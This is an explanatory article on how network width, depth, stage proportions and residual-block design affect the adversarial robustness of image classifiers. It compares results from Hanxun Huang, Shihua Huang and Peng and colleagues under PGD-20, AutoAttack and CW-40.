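# How network width, depth and block design affect adversarial robustness

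## How is a network trained to resist adversarial images, and what do width and depth cost?

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly to make an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, get it wrong. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training, the most successful defence so far, trains the network on such images. It is only partly effective, and the result depends on the network's shape as well as the training. Hanxun Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* that shrinking a network's last group of layers can make it more robust. Judging such a finding requires knowing how strong the attacks were and how much computation each network used.

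### The attack and the training

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. The attacker can usually change each number by at most 8 in either direction, or 8/255 of the full range. The attacker also knows the whole network, including its weights.

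Ordinary training gives no protection at this limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain, includes one ordinarily trained network for reference. It correctly classifies 94.78% of clean test images, but 0.00% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks. The share of images a network classifies correctly under attack is called its robust accuracy.

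Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the training problem in the form that nearly all later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the alteration, whose entries may not exceed $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The loss $L$ is normally cross-entropy, which rises as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted alteration that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

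Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient shows, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD moves every number by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then brings any number that has moved more than 8/255 from its original value back to that limit. Hanxun Huang and colleagues trained with ten steps of 2/255 and tested with PGD-20, which takes twenty steps of 0.8/255.

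Once PGD has produced its altered image, the weights are updated as if that image were an ordinary training example. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions when the attack reaches the true maximum of the loss. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes about eleven such pairs of passes where ordinary training takes one. Any arithmetic that the architecture adds to each pass is therefore also repeated about eleven times.

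Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under PGD-20. The same architecture had reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points. Some small networks trained against a PGD attacker put every image in the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate classifiers. They argue that a robust network needs a more complicated decision boundary because the boundary must stay clear of the whole box of permitted alterations around each image, as well as separate the images themselves. This work led to the common belief that bigger networks are more robust.

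### Variants of the training

Standard adversarial training minimises only the loss on attacked images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, which minimises the loss on clean images plus a penalty, with an adjustable weight, for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions. The clean loss addresses images the network misclassifies even without an attack, while the penalty addresses images it classifies correctly but that lie too close to a decision boundary.

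MART, which Zou, Wang and colleagues presented in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, trains on attacked images and puts a heavier penalty on those the network classifies poorly. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the penalty's weighting factor as one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct class on the clean image.

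Other methods change the training data. Robust self-training, the method of *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), adds 500,000 images from a larger collection and uses an already trained model to select and label them. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses images generated by a diffusion model and reaches 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside photographs.

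Hanxun Huang and colleagues trained the same network, WRN-34-12, with four of these methods, which makes the differences easy to see.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Drop from PGD-20 to AutoAttack (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.20% | 53.09% | 49.18% | 3.91 |
| TRADES | 84.59% | 56.01% | 51.83% | 4.18 |
| MART | 82.62% | 57.95% | 51.21% | 6.74 |
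| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 90.36% | 65.56% | 60.96% | 4.60 |

The extra images raise the accuracy of standard training under AutoAttack by almost twelve points, far more than changing the loss does. MART leads TRADES by about two points under PGD-20 but trails it by 0.62 points under AutoAttack, so the choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. These figures come from each network's best checkpoint, the saved state that scored highest under PGD-20. Robust accuracy often peaks and then declines as adversarial training continues. By the last checkpoint, the network with standard training had fallen from 49.18% to 46.06% under AutoAttack, a larger change than a gain of one or two points from a new architecture.

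### Why AutoAttack scores are lower

A successful attack proves that a network fails on an image, but when an attack is unsuccessful, a better one might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and weaker attacks tend to overestimate it more.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced much of PGD's weakness to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, each time restarting from the best point so far. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. On one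 published CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% of the images correctly classified, while AutoAttack left 40.22%.

Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so it turns positive once the attack succeeds. The denominator is the gap between the highest and the third-highest score, so multiplying every score by the same positive factor doesn't change the ratio.

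AutoAttack runs four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using a variant of the new loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The combined score is lower than the score under any single attack because attacks of similar strength succeed on different images. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% under the four attacks separately, and 44.04% under all four together. PGD-20 is not one of the four, so its score is not guaranteed to be higher than AutoAttack's, but in practice it nearly always is. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported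 for 48 of 49 published models without random components, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted AutoAttack because it needs no tuning for each new model and had already lowered almost every published score. The leaderboard uses the 8/255 limit for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. It excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making the network much more robust. The organisers rerun each evaluation and mark entries that used extra data.

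AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness, so its score is not treated as final. The software prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, and the leaderboard accepts lower figures from attacks tailored to a particular model. For one model, the original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and a simple tailored attack lowered it to 7.40%.

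### Inside a wide residual network

Most networks in these comparisons are wide residual networks, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). These networks consist mainly of convolutions, layers that slide small filters, here three by three pixels, across their input. Each filter produces one channel, a map of how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. A residual block applies two convolutions and adds the result to the block's input.

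The network starts with a single convolution of 16 channels, followed by three stages of residual blocks. All blocks in a stage work at the same resolution, which is 32 by 32 in the first stage, 16 by 16 in the second and 8 by 8 in the third. The number of channels doubles whenever the resolution halves. After the third stage, the network averages each channel over the image, and a last layer picks the class. Depth here means the number of blocks in a stage, and width means the number of channels in its convolutions.

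In the name WRN-34-10, 34 is the number of layers and 10 is the width factor. The stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels, ten times as many as in the narrow original. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) gives the number of layers as four more than six times the number of blocks per stage, so a 34-layer network has five blocks in each stage.

A three-by-three convolution has nine weights for every pair of input and output channels. With 160 input and 160 output channels, that makes 9 × 160 × 160 = 230,400 parameters. Doubling both channel counts quadruples the number of parameters. FLOPs, the arithmetic operations needed to process one image, also depend on resolution, because the network applies each weight once at every position of the output. The first stage has 1,024 positions, the second 256 and the third 64. From one stage to the next, the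 number of positions falls by a factor of four and the number of weights per convolution rises by a factor of four, so the FLOPs per convolution stay the same. In the table, a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation.

| Stage of WRN-34-10 | Resolution | Channels | Parameters in one full convolution | Parameters in the stage | Operations in one full block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
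| 1 | 32 × 32 | 160 | 230,400 | 2.1 million | 472 million |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 320 | 921,600 | 8.8 million | 472 million |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 640 | 3,686,400 | 35.2 million | 472 million |

The last stage holds about three quarters of the network's 46 million parameters but does only about a third of its work. (The first block of each stage is somewhat cheaper than the rest, because it receives fewer channels.)

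Parameters and FLOPs grow in proportion to depth and with the square of width. Running time does not scale the same way, because graphics processors handle a few wide layers more efficiently than many thin ones. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that their WRN-40-4 trained eight times faster than a thin 1,001-layer network with a similar number of parameters.

### Equal parameters, unequal compute

The last stage has many parameters but takes no more computation than the others, so moving capacity to earlier stages affects parameter count and operation count very differently. Hanxun Huang and colleagues tested several such rearrangements. The operation counts below are calculated from the layer sizes.

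| Network | Blocks per stage | Width factors | Parameters | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 10 | 46.2 million | 6.7 billion |
| Narrower last stage | 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 4 | 17.1 million | 4.8 billion |
| Shorter last stage, longer early ones | 9, 7, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 22.2 million | 7.6 billion |
| WRN-34-12 | 5, 5, 5 | 12, 12, 12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion |
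| WRN-34-R | 5, 5, 5 | 20, 20, 8 | 68.1 million | 19.1 billion |

Narrowing only the last stage removes 63% of the parameters of WRN-34-10 and 28% of its operations. The network with 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages has less than half the parameters of WRN-34-10 but needs about 14% more operations. This is because it has 17 blocks instead of 15, and a block needs nearly the same number of operations in every stage.

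The gap is widest in the last two rows. WRN-34-R, which Hanxun Huang and colleagues built by narrowing the last stage and then doubling every width, has almost the same number of parameters as WRN-34-12 but needs twice the FLOPs. To compare networks fairly, researchers therefore have to state which of the two they hold fixed. Huang and colleagues fixed the parameters, so they chose WRN-34-12 as the baseline. If they had fixed the FLOPs, the uniformly widened baseline would have been roughly a WRN-34-17, with about 133 million parameters.

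## Does it matter where in the network the width and depth are placed?

Most people enlarge a wide residual network by adding the same number of blocks, or applying the same width factor, to all three stages. Hanxun Huang and colleagues tested whether an equal split is best by training many versions of WRN-34-10 that differed only in the size of each stage. Networks with a smaller last stage were more robust. The gain is smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. For their final network, WRN-34-R, about half of the gain disappears when it is compared with a network that uses as much computation.

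### The search over depth and width

They first varied depth, giving each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and keeping the width factor at 10, for a total of 125 networks. They gave each network standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tested it against PGD-20 on the whole test set. The standard network, with five blocks in every stage, ranked 45th. The table lists the top five and the standard network.

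| Blocks per stage | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 1 | 22.2 million | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| 9, 9, 1 | 25.9 million | 86.90% | 53.65% |
| 7, 9, 3 | 39.7 million | 86.91% | 53.16% |
| 7, 7, 1 | 21.3 million | 87.01% | 52.97% |
| 7, 5, 1 | 17.6 million | 86.82% | 52.93% |
| 5, 5, 5 (standard) | 46.2 million | 87.06% | 51.43% |

The best network has less than half the parameters of the standard one and scores 2.60 percentage points higher. Clean accuracy hardly varies, so these networks differ mainly in how well they withstand the attack. The number of parameters was a poor guide to robustness. Some networks with 20 million parameters beat networks with more than 80 million, and networks of about 20 million differed from one another by up to six points.

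All five leading networks have a short last stage and at least seven blocks in the first. Hanxun Huang and colleagues varied the depth of one stage at a time, keeping five blocks in each of the other two. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell when they removed blocks from the first or second stage and rose when they removed blocks from the last.

The width search varied one stage at a time instead of covering the full grid. Reducing the width factor of the last stage from 10 to 8, 6 and 4 raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.04% to 52.62%, 53.57% and 54.28%, but at a factor of 2 it fell to 53.95%. Narrowing either of the other stages lowered robust accuracy until the factor reached 4, and further narrowing made little difference. The network with width factors 10, 10 and 4 is about as robust as the best network from the depth search and has fewer parameters, at 17.1 million.

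They then kept the proportions 10, 10 and 4 and multiplied all three widths by a common ratio. Halving the widths gave a network with 4.3 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as WRN-34-10, yet its accuracy under PGD-20 was about two points higher, at 54.07%. Doubling them to make WRN-34-R quadrupled the parameters of the 10, 10, 4 network but raised its accuracy by only 0.36 points in this set of runs, from 54.99% to 55.35%.

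Reducing both depth and width in the last stage gave no further improvement. A network with one block and a width factor of 2 in that stage fell back to about 52% accuracy under PGD-20, the level of WRN-34-10. Removing the stage altogether lowered robust accuracy to two points below WRN-34-10. Hanxun Huang and colleagues also combined each of the five best depth settings with each of the five width settings. None of the 25 networks beat the one that only changed the widths to 10, 10 and 4, and many needed more computation. They report that the network with 7, 9 and 3 blocks and widths 10, 10 and 4 uses twice the FLOPs of WRN-34-10, but its layer sizes give about 7.5 billion against 6.7 billion, which is only 12% more.

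### Chance and selection

The 0.36 points that WRN-34-R gained from its extra parameters could easily be chance, because networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights rarely get the same score. In the checklist that NeurIPS requires, Hanxun Huang and colleagues answered that they had reported error bars, but their results tables give a single figure for each network. Two architectures appear in both the depth and width results with different scores, so they were apparently trained at least twice. WRN-34-10 scores 51.43% under PGD-20 in the depth results and 52.04% in the width results, and the 10, 10, 4 network scores 54.28% and 54.99%. These differences of 0.61 and 0.71 points are both larger than WRN-34-R's gain.

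Other groups have measured this variation directly. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), ten trainings of WRN-28-10 with TRADES gave a robust accuracy of 54.44% with a spread of 0.39 points, under AutoAttack combined with another strong attack. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Shihua Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained WRN-34-12 three times with standard adversarial training and found a standard deviation of 0.40 points under PGD-20. If 125 equally good networks varied by that much, the best result would be about one point above the average by chance. The lead of 2.60 points over the standard network is too large to be explained by chance alone, and the one-stage-at-a-time tests support this conclusion. Neighbours within the top five differ by half a point or less, so their order means little.

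Hanxun Huang and colleagues also used the CIFAR-10 test images to choose both the architecture and the best checkpoint of each network, then reported final results on the same images. A separate validation set would have avoided this selection bias. Choosing checkpoints this way favours every network in the comparison, but only the new design benefits from the architecture choice.

### WRN-34-R under AutoAttack

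The search used only the PGD-20 attack. For the final test, Hanxun Huang and colleagues trained WRN-34-R and the parameter-matched WRN-34-12 with four methods and compared them under several attacks. The gains below are in percentage points and come from the best checkpoints.

| Training method | WRN-34-12, AutoAttack | WRN-34-R, AutoAttack | Gain, AutoAttack | Gain, PGD-20 | Gain, clean images |
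|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 49.18% | 50.03% | 0.85 | 2.26 | 0.65 |
| TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.43 |
| MART | 51.21% | 52.48% | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 60.96% | 61.56% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

They report a consistent gain of 1 to 3 points across all the attacks, datasets and networks they tried. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, however, two of the four gains are below one point and none reaches two. The two attacks differ most for standard adversarial training, where the gain is 2.26 points under PGD-20 but 0.85 under AutoAttack. They also selected the design using standard adversarial training and PGD-20, so the 2.26-point gain is probably somewhat overstated.

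At the last checkpoint, the gains under AutoAttack are 0.69, 2.42, 2.22 and 0.59 points, in the order of the table. They are larger for TRADES and MART because WRN-34-R lost less robustness late in training than WRN-34-12 did, which doesn't help a practitioner who stops at the best checkpoint.

Some of the improvement comes from better classification of ordinary images. An image can count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly without an attack, so a rise in clean accuracy tends to raise robust accuracy. With TRADES, 61.3% of the images that WRN-34-12 classified correctly were still classified correctly under AutoAttack. If that share had stayed the same, WRN-34-R's higher clean accuracy would have added 0.88 points, about half of the 1.63-point improvement. The same calculation attributes about half of the improvement to clean accuracy for MART, two fifths for standard training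 and a fifth for training with extra images.

Changes to training can match these gains without a new architecture. In an appendix, Hanxun Huang and colleagues trained WRN-34-R with 500,000 extra images and added weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. This raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 61.56% to 62.54%, a larger gain than the new layout gave WRN-34-12. The two methods can be combined, but the resulting improvement can't be credited to the layout alone.

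### Does the Lipschitz bound explain the result?

Hanxun Huang and colleagues explain their findings through the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change as its inputs change. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. A network with a small $L$ cannot change its output scores much in response to a small alteration, which makes its decisions harder to overturn.

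Nobody can compute $L$ exactly for a large network, so they derive an upper bound. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's largest singular value is the most by which it can stretch any input. The activation functions between the layers don't stretch anything further. The constant for the whole network is therefore at most the product of the largest singular values of all its layers. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, a known theorem limits the expected largest singular value by the dimensions of the matrix. For convolutions this leads to

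$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\Big(m_j\sqrt{W_{j-1}}+(m_j-k_j+1)\sqrt{W_j}\Big)\,\sigma_j$$

where $m_j$ is the height and width of the layer's input in pixels, $k_j$ the filter size, $W_{j-1}$ and $W_j$ the numbers of input and output channels, and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of the weights. More channels make each factor larger, and more layers add more factors. Wider and deeper networks therefore have a higher bound. Against this, the authors set adversarial training's need for capacity.

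In the experiments, narrowing the last stage helped and narrowing the other two did harm, but the bound does not explain this difference. Cutting a stage's width factor from 10 to 4 multiplies the factor in the bound for every layer in that stage by $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63, if $\sigma_j$ stays the same. These factors are multiplied together, so the effect on the bound is nearly the same whichever stage is cut.

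WRN-34-R is an even harder case. Compared with WRN-34-12, its 20 convolutions in the first two stages have width factors of 20 instead of 12, and its 10 convolutions in the last stage have 8 instead of 12. Leaving aside the layers where two stages meet, the bound changes by a factor of

$$\left(\tfrac{20}{12}\right)^{10}\times\left(\tfrac{8}{12}\right)^{5}\approx 22.$$

The more robust network has a bound about 22 times as high. Training may change $\sigma_j$ and therefore this ratio, and an upper bound can be far above the true constant. Either way, the formula can't explain why WRN-34-R is more robust.

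The authors also measured an empirical Lipschitz constant. For each test image, they used PGD-20 to search for the allowed perturbation with the largest ratio of output change to perturbation size, then averaged these ratios across images. Making the last stage shallower or narrower lowered this average and raised perturbation stability, the share of images on which the attack could not change the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

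A lower Lipschitz constant is not enough to make a network more robust. Narrowing the second stage lowered the constant of the whole network, but clean accuracy, stability and robust accuracy did not improve. Narrowing the first stage to a width factor of 4 lowered the constant measured at that stage's blocks but not the constant of the whole network. In WRN-34-R, the constant is higher than in WRN-34-12 through the wide early stages, then falls in the narrow last stage and ends lower than in WRN-34-12. Hanxun Huang and colleagues conjecture that the last stage has more influence because it is closest to the output.

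The empirical constant is also a weak explanation because it is measured with PGD-20, the same attack that produces the robustness scores. A network that resists PGD-20 will tend to have a low constant whatever the reason for its resistance. The trade-off with capacity can fit any outcome after the fact, since any gain from a cut can be attributed to the lower constant and any loss to reduced capacity. Testing this explanation would require measuring in advance how much capacity each stage needs.

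*NERO-Net* (2026), which searches automatically for robust architectures, raises a related objection. Hanxun Huang's and Shihua Huang's groups both studied adversarially trained networks, so it is hard to tell what the architecture contributes by itself. A narrow last stage might make a network inherently steadier, or it might only help adversarial training find better weights. The distinction matters for the theory, which starts from random weights, but less for someone choosing a network for adversarial training, who benefits either way.

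### The comparison at equal compute

Another possible explanation is that WRN-34-R uses more computation per image. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) infers that parameter count and FLOPs both affect robustness, and that this is why earlier studies of model size contradicted one another. Extra computation cannot explain the original finding, because narrowing only the last stage of WRN-34-10 makes it more robust under PGD-20 while reducing its FLOPs. But it could explain much of the advantage of WRN-34-R, which has double the FLOPs.

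Shihua Huang and colleagues supplied the missing comparison by retraining both networks, and several uniformly scaled ones, with TRADES, using three random seeds for each network. The table gives the mean results on CIFAR-10, with the standard deviation for AutoAttack.

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.2 billion | 84.62% | 51.66 ± 0.29% |
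| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 84.93% | 51.97 ± 0.09% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 85.22% | 52.63 ± 0.18% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 19.1 billion | 85.80% | 53.23 ± 0.07% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 billion | 85.51% | 52.80 ± 0.14% |

WRN-34-R beat WRN-34-12 by 1.26 points. That is less than the 1.63 points its designers reported for the same training method, but many times the variation between seeds, so the advantage at equal parameter count is real. Against WRN-46-14, which needs almost as many FLOPs as WRN-34-R, the lead falls to 0.60 points. Uniform scaling with the same computation would therefore have produced roughly half of the 1.26-point gain.

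A 0.60-point advantage remains for the smaller last stage, and WRN-34-R achieves it with about half the parameters of WRN-46-14. WRN-34-R also beats WRN-70-16, which uses twice the FLOPs and almost four times the parameters. Uniform scaling improves robustness inefficiently here, since going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 multiplies the FLOPs by more than seven and adds only 1.14 points under AutoAttack.

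### Better proportions between the stages

Shihua Huang and colleagues also ran a larger search of their own, varying depth and width separately. For each stage, they tried seven depths, from 2 to 11 blocks, and eight width factors, from 4 to 20. They trained networks with all 343 depth combinations and all 512 width combinations on CIFAR-10 using TRADES, then tested them against CW-40, a 40-step gradient attack that directly optimizes the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

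They conclude that neither depth nor width correlates substantially with robust accuracy, but their figures suggest a difference between the two. The rank correlation was 0.561 for depth and only 0.220 for width, where 1 would mean that larger networks were always more robust and 0 that size had no bearing on the order. Adding blocks was therefore a fairly reliable way to improve robustness, more so than adding channels without regard to where in the network they went.

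They grouped networks with the same total depth or total width, ranked each group by robust accuracy, and averaged the proportions of the top networks. This gave ratios across the three stages of 2:2:1 for the number of blocks and 2:2.5:1 for the width factors. The lowest-ranked networks in each group had large last stages. Working independently, with a different training loss and attack, they confirmed that the last stage should be smaller. But they recommend a much milder cut in depth than the earlier search, whose best setting had nine blocks in the first stage and one in the last.

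With equal width factors, each stage has twice as many channels as the one before, so width factors of 2:2.5:1 correspond to channel counts in the ratio 2:5:4. The last stage still has more channels than the first, but fewer than the second.

These ratios leave open how to divide a budget between depth and width overall. Shihua Huang and colleagues kept the FLOPs fixed and varied the share of depth, which they define as

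$$r_D=\frac{\text{total blocks}}{\text{total blocks}+\text{total of the width factors}}.$$

Robust accuracy under CW-40 rose with the depth share, which is the number of blocks divided by the sum of blocks and width factors, up to about 0.7 and then dropped quickly. The peak was in about the same place at 5 billion and 20 billion FLOPs, and it is the source of the rule that the ratio of depth to width should be 7:3. The share has no meaning outside this formula, since it adds blocks to width factors, but it allows a direct comparison between designs. It is 0.33 for WRN-34-10, which has 15 blocks and width factors that total 30, and 0.24 for WRN-34-R.

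The formula also suggests why the earlier attempt by Hanxun Huang and colleagues to combine depth and width failed. They combined different cuts to the last stage, but all 25 of their networks kept a width factor of 10 in the first two stages, which they never narrowed to make room for more blocks. None of the networks had more than 19 blocks, and the highest share of depth among them was 0.46, well below the peak.

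WRN-A1, the smallest network built by the new rule, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks in its three stages, with width factors of 5, 7 and 3. The blocks sum to 35 and the width factors to 15, so depth's share of the total is 0.7. WRN-A1 is about as robust as WRN-34-R under CW-40, with 3.8 times fewer parameters and FLOPs. For a small network, Shihua Huang and colleagues found that scaling depth and width together gave about two points more accuracy under CW-40 than scaling depth alone, and about one point more than scaling width alone.

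*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already suggested that adding depth improves robustness more than adding width. WRN-46-15 took about as long to train as the wider, shallower WRN-28-20, but its robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher, or 0.66 points higher when both trained with additional data. Both networks had equal stages, so the advantage of depth does not depend on shrinking the last stage.

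## What do deeper, narrower networks and a different residual block add?

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, also recommend deeper, narrower networks, and they change the network's first layers and the layers inside each residual block. They chose these changes on ImageNet, then applied them to CIFAR-10. When trained there with up to a million generated images, the rebuilt networks were 0.31 to 3.51 percentage points more accurate under AutoAttack than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. They also need more computation. Shihua Huang and colleagues disagree with two of the changes.

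### The ratio of width to depth

Peng and colleagues started with ResNet-50, a four-stage residual network with about 26 million parameters that researchers often use on ImageNet. Each of its blocks is a bottleneck, in which a one-by-one convolution reduces the number of channels, a three-by-three convolution works on the reduced set, and another one-by-one convolution expands it again. Adversarial training on ImageNet is slow, so they used Fast-AT, which replaces the multi-step training attack with a single step. They tested the trained networks with PGD-10, a ten-step attack.

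They describe a network's shape by its width-depth (WD) ratio:

$$R_{\mathrm{WD}}=\frac{W_1/D_1+W_2/D_2+\dots+W_{n-1}/D_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of stages, $W_i$ the number of channels in the three-by-three convolutions of stage $i$, and $D_i$ the number of blocks in that stage. The sum leaves out the last stage because earlier work had found that shrinking it helps. ResNet-50 has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, so its ratio is

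$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{64}{3}+\tfrac{128}{4}+\tfrac{256}{6}\right)=32.$$

Peng and colleagues sampled random networks with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels. Both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-10 tended to fall as the ratio rose, although training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero. They took the most accurate tenth of the networks at each attack strength, and the ratios common to these groups ran from 7.5 to 13.5. Their rebuilt network, Ra ResNet-50, has 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks with 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels, which gives

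$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{36}{5}+\tfrac{72}{8}+\tfrac{140}{13}\right)\approx 8.99.$$

Because the ratio is an average, networks can share the same value even if they have different numbers of stages or divide their blocks among them differently. *RobArch* (2023), an earlier ImageNet study by the same group, found that networks with five or six stages were much less robust than those with four. Networks were more robust when each stage had more blocks than the one before, except the last, which had far fewer. Ra ResNet-50 has this pattern.

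### The stem, channel reweighting and SiLU

The stem, the group of layers before the first stage, halves the image's resolution twice in ResNet-50, first with a seven-by-seven convolution and then with a pooling layer. Many transformers, the other main family of image networks, cut the image into separate square patches. Peng and colleagues removed the pooling layer and had the first residual block do the second halving. This postponed downsampling raised ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 by 2.49 points, while four-by-four patches raised it by 1.09. Making the patches overlap more closed the gap, which suggests that hard borders between patches are partly responsible for it. Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels added 1.47 points and only 10,000 parameters.

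Squeeze-and-excitation lets the network adjust the strength of each channel for each image. It averages every channel over the image to get a list of numbers $z$, and two small layers turn the list into one weight per channel:

$$s=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(A_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A_1 z)\big)$$

The sigmoid keeps each weight between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies each channel by its weight. The matrix $A_1$ shortens the list from $C$ numbers to $C/r$, and $A_2$ restores its length. The reduction ratio $r$ therefore controls how much information passes from $A_1$ to $A_2$. Peng and colleagues use $r=4$.

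Their last change replaces ReLU, the usual activation function, with SiLU, also called Swish. ReLU returns $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope jumps at zero. SiLU returns $x/(1+e^{-x})$, a smooth curve of similar shape. Smooth functions give more informative gradients, which adversarial training uses both to attack the network and to update its weights.

The table gives the gain from each change to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in percentage points under PGD-10 at 4/255. Peng and colleagues trained each network in the cumulative sequence three times.

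| Change | Gain when added alone | Gain when added in sequence | Accuracy after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New depths and widths | 3.28 | 3.28 | 33.87% |
| Convolutional stem | 2.49 (postponed downsampling), 1.47 (wider output) | 1.03 | 34.90% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 2.05 | 1.53 | 36.43% |
| SiLU | 3.48 | 3.22 | 39.65% |

The sequence raises accuracy by 9.06 points, from 30.59%, but the gains from making each change separately add up to 12.77 points. The effects partly overlap, so the gain attributed to each change depends on the order. If the stem had come first, its postponed downsampling alone would have added 2.49 points, leaving less for the later changes to add. *RobArch* reports a more extreme case, in which three width settings that had each helped separately made the network less robust when combined.

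### Gains on CIFAR-10

Each Ra network is named after the ordinary network with roughly the same parameter count. Ra WRN-34-12, for example, has stages of 18, 20 and 5 blocks, all with a width factor of 9, and is about 90 layers deep. The next table gives the gains under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. For the last column, Peng and colleagues used the recipe of Wang and colleagues with one million generated images.

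| Ordinary network | Parameters | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | MART | 1 million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 0.97 | 1.32 | 2.02 | not tested |
| WRN-22-10 | 27 million | 2.92 | 0.65 | not tested | not tested |
| WRN-28-10 | 37 million | 3.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 3.45 |
| WRN-34-12 | 67 million | 2.43 | not tested | not tested | 2.88 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 1.94 | not tested | not tested | 1.31 |

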